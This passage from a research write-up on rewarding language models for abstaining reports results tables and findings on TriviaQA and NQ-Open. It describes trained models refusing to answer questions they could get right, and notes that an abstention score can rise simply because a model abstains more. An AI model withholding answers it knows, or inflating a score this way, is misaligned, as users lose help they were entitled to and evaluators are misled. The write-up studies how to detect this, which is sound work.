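| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model some selectivity, but also made it withhold many correct answers. Per 100 TriviaQA questions, the trained model gave about 28 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer correct ones than with the prompt alone. It didn't learn to follow the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points, about the same as the 2.2-point drop in a version whose reward ignored the threshold. Differences between the four training versions were inconclusive, and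 each run used only 504 questions, so a larger run might do better.

The selector gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the calibrated filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. Both filters chose among identical answers, so the selector's advantage came from recognising errors better. But on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below always abstaining, partly because automatic grading rejected valid answers. After a partial human review, the selector's score was −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always abstaining.

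### Choosing a score that developers may train on

The average threshold score is the safest single target tested. It improved models' ability to recognise their errors without teaching them to stay silent, and it lets the user choose a threshold later. A penalty of 1 also worked well in TruthRL and on Mohamadi and colleagues' maths problems, with a modest loss of correct answers when the model had a good chance of knowing them. Much higher penalties are useful for testing a system meant for high-stakes work, but training with one from the start may produce a model that abstains on questions it can answer.

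The score alone won't show whether a model is abstaining on questions it could answer, because the score can rise as the model abstains more. Testers should therefore rerun abstained questions with abstention forbidden and report how many the model gets right. They should also include kinds of questions that the developer is unlikely to have trained on, since even the methods that worked best on familiar questions could score lower on obscure facts than abstaining every time. The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, so frontier models may respond differently to the same rewards.
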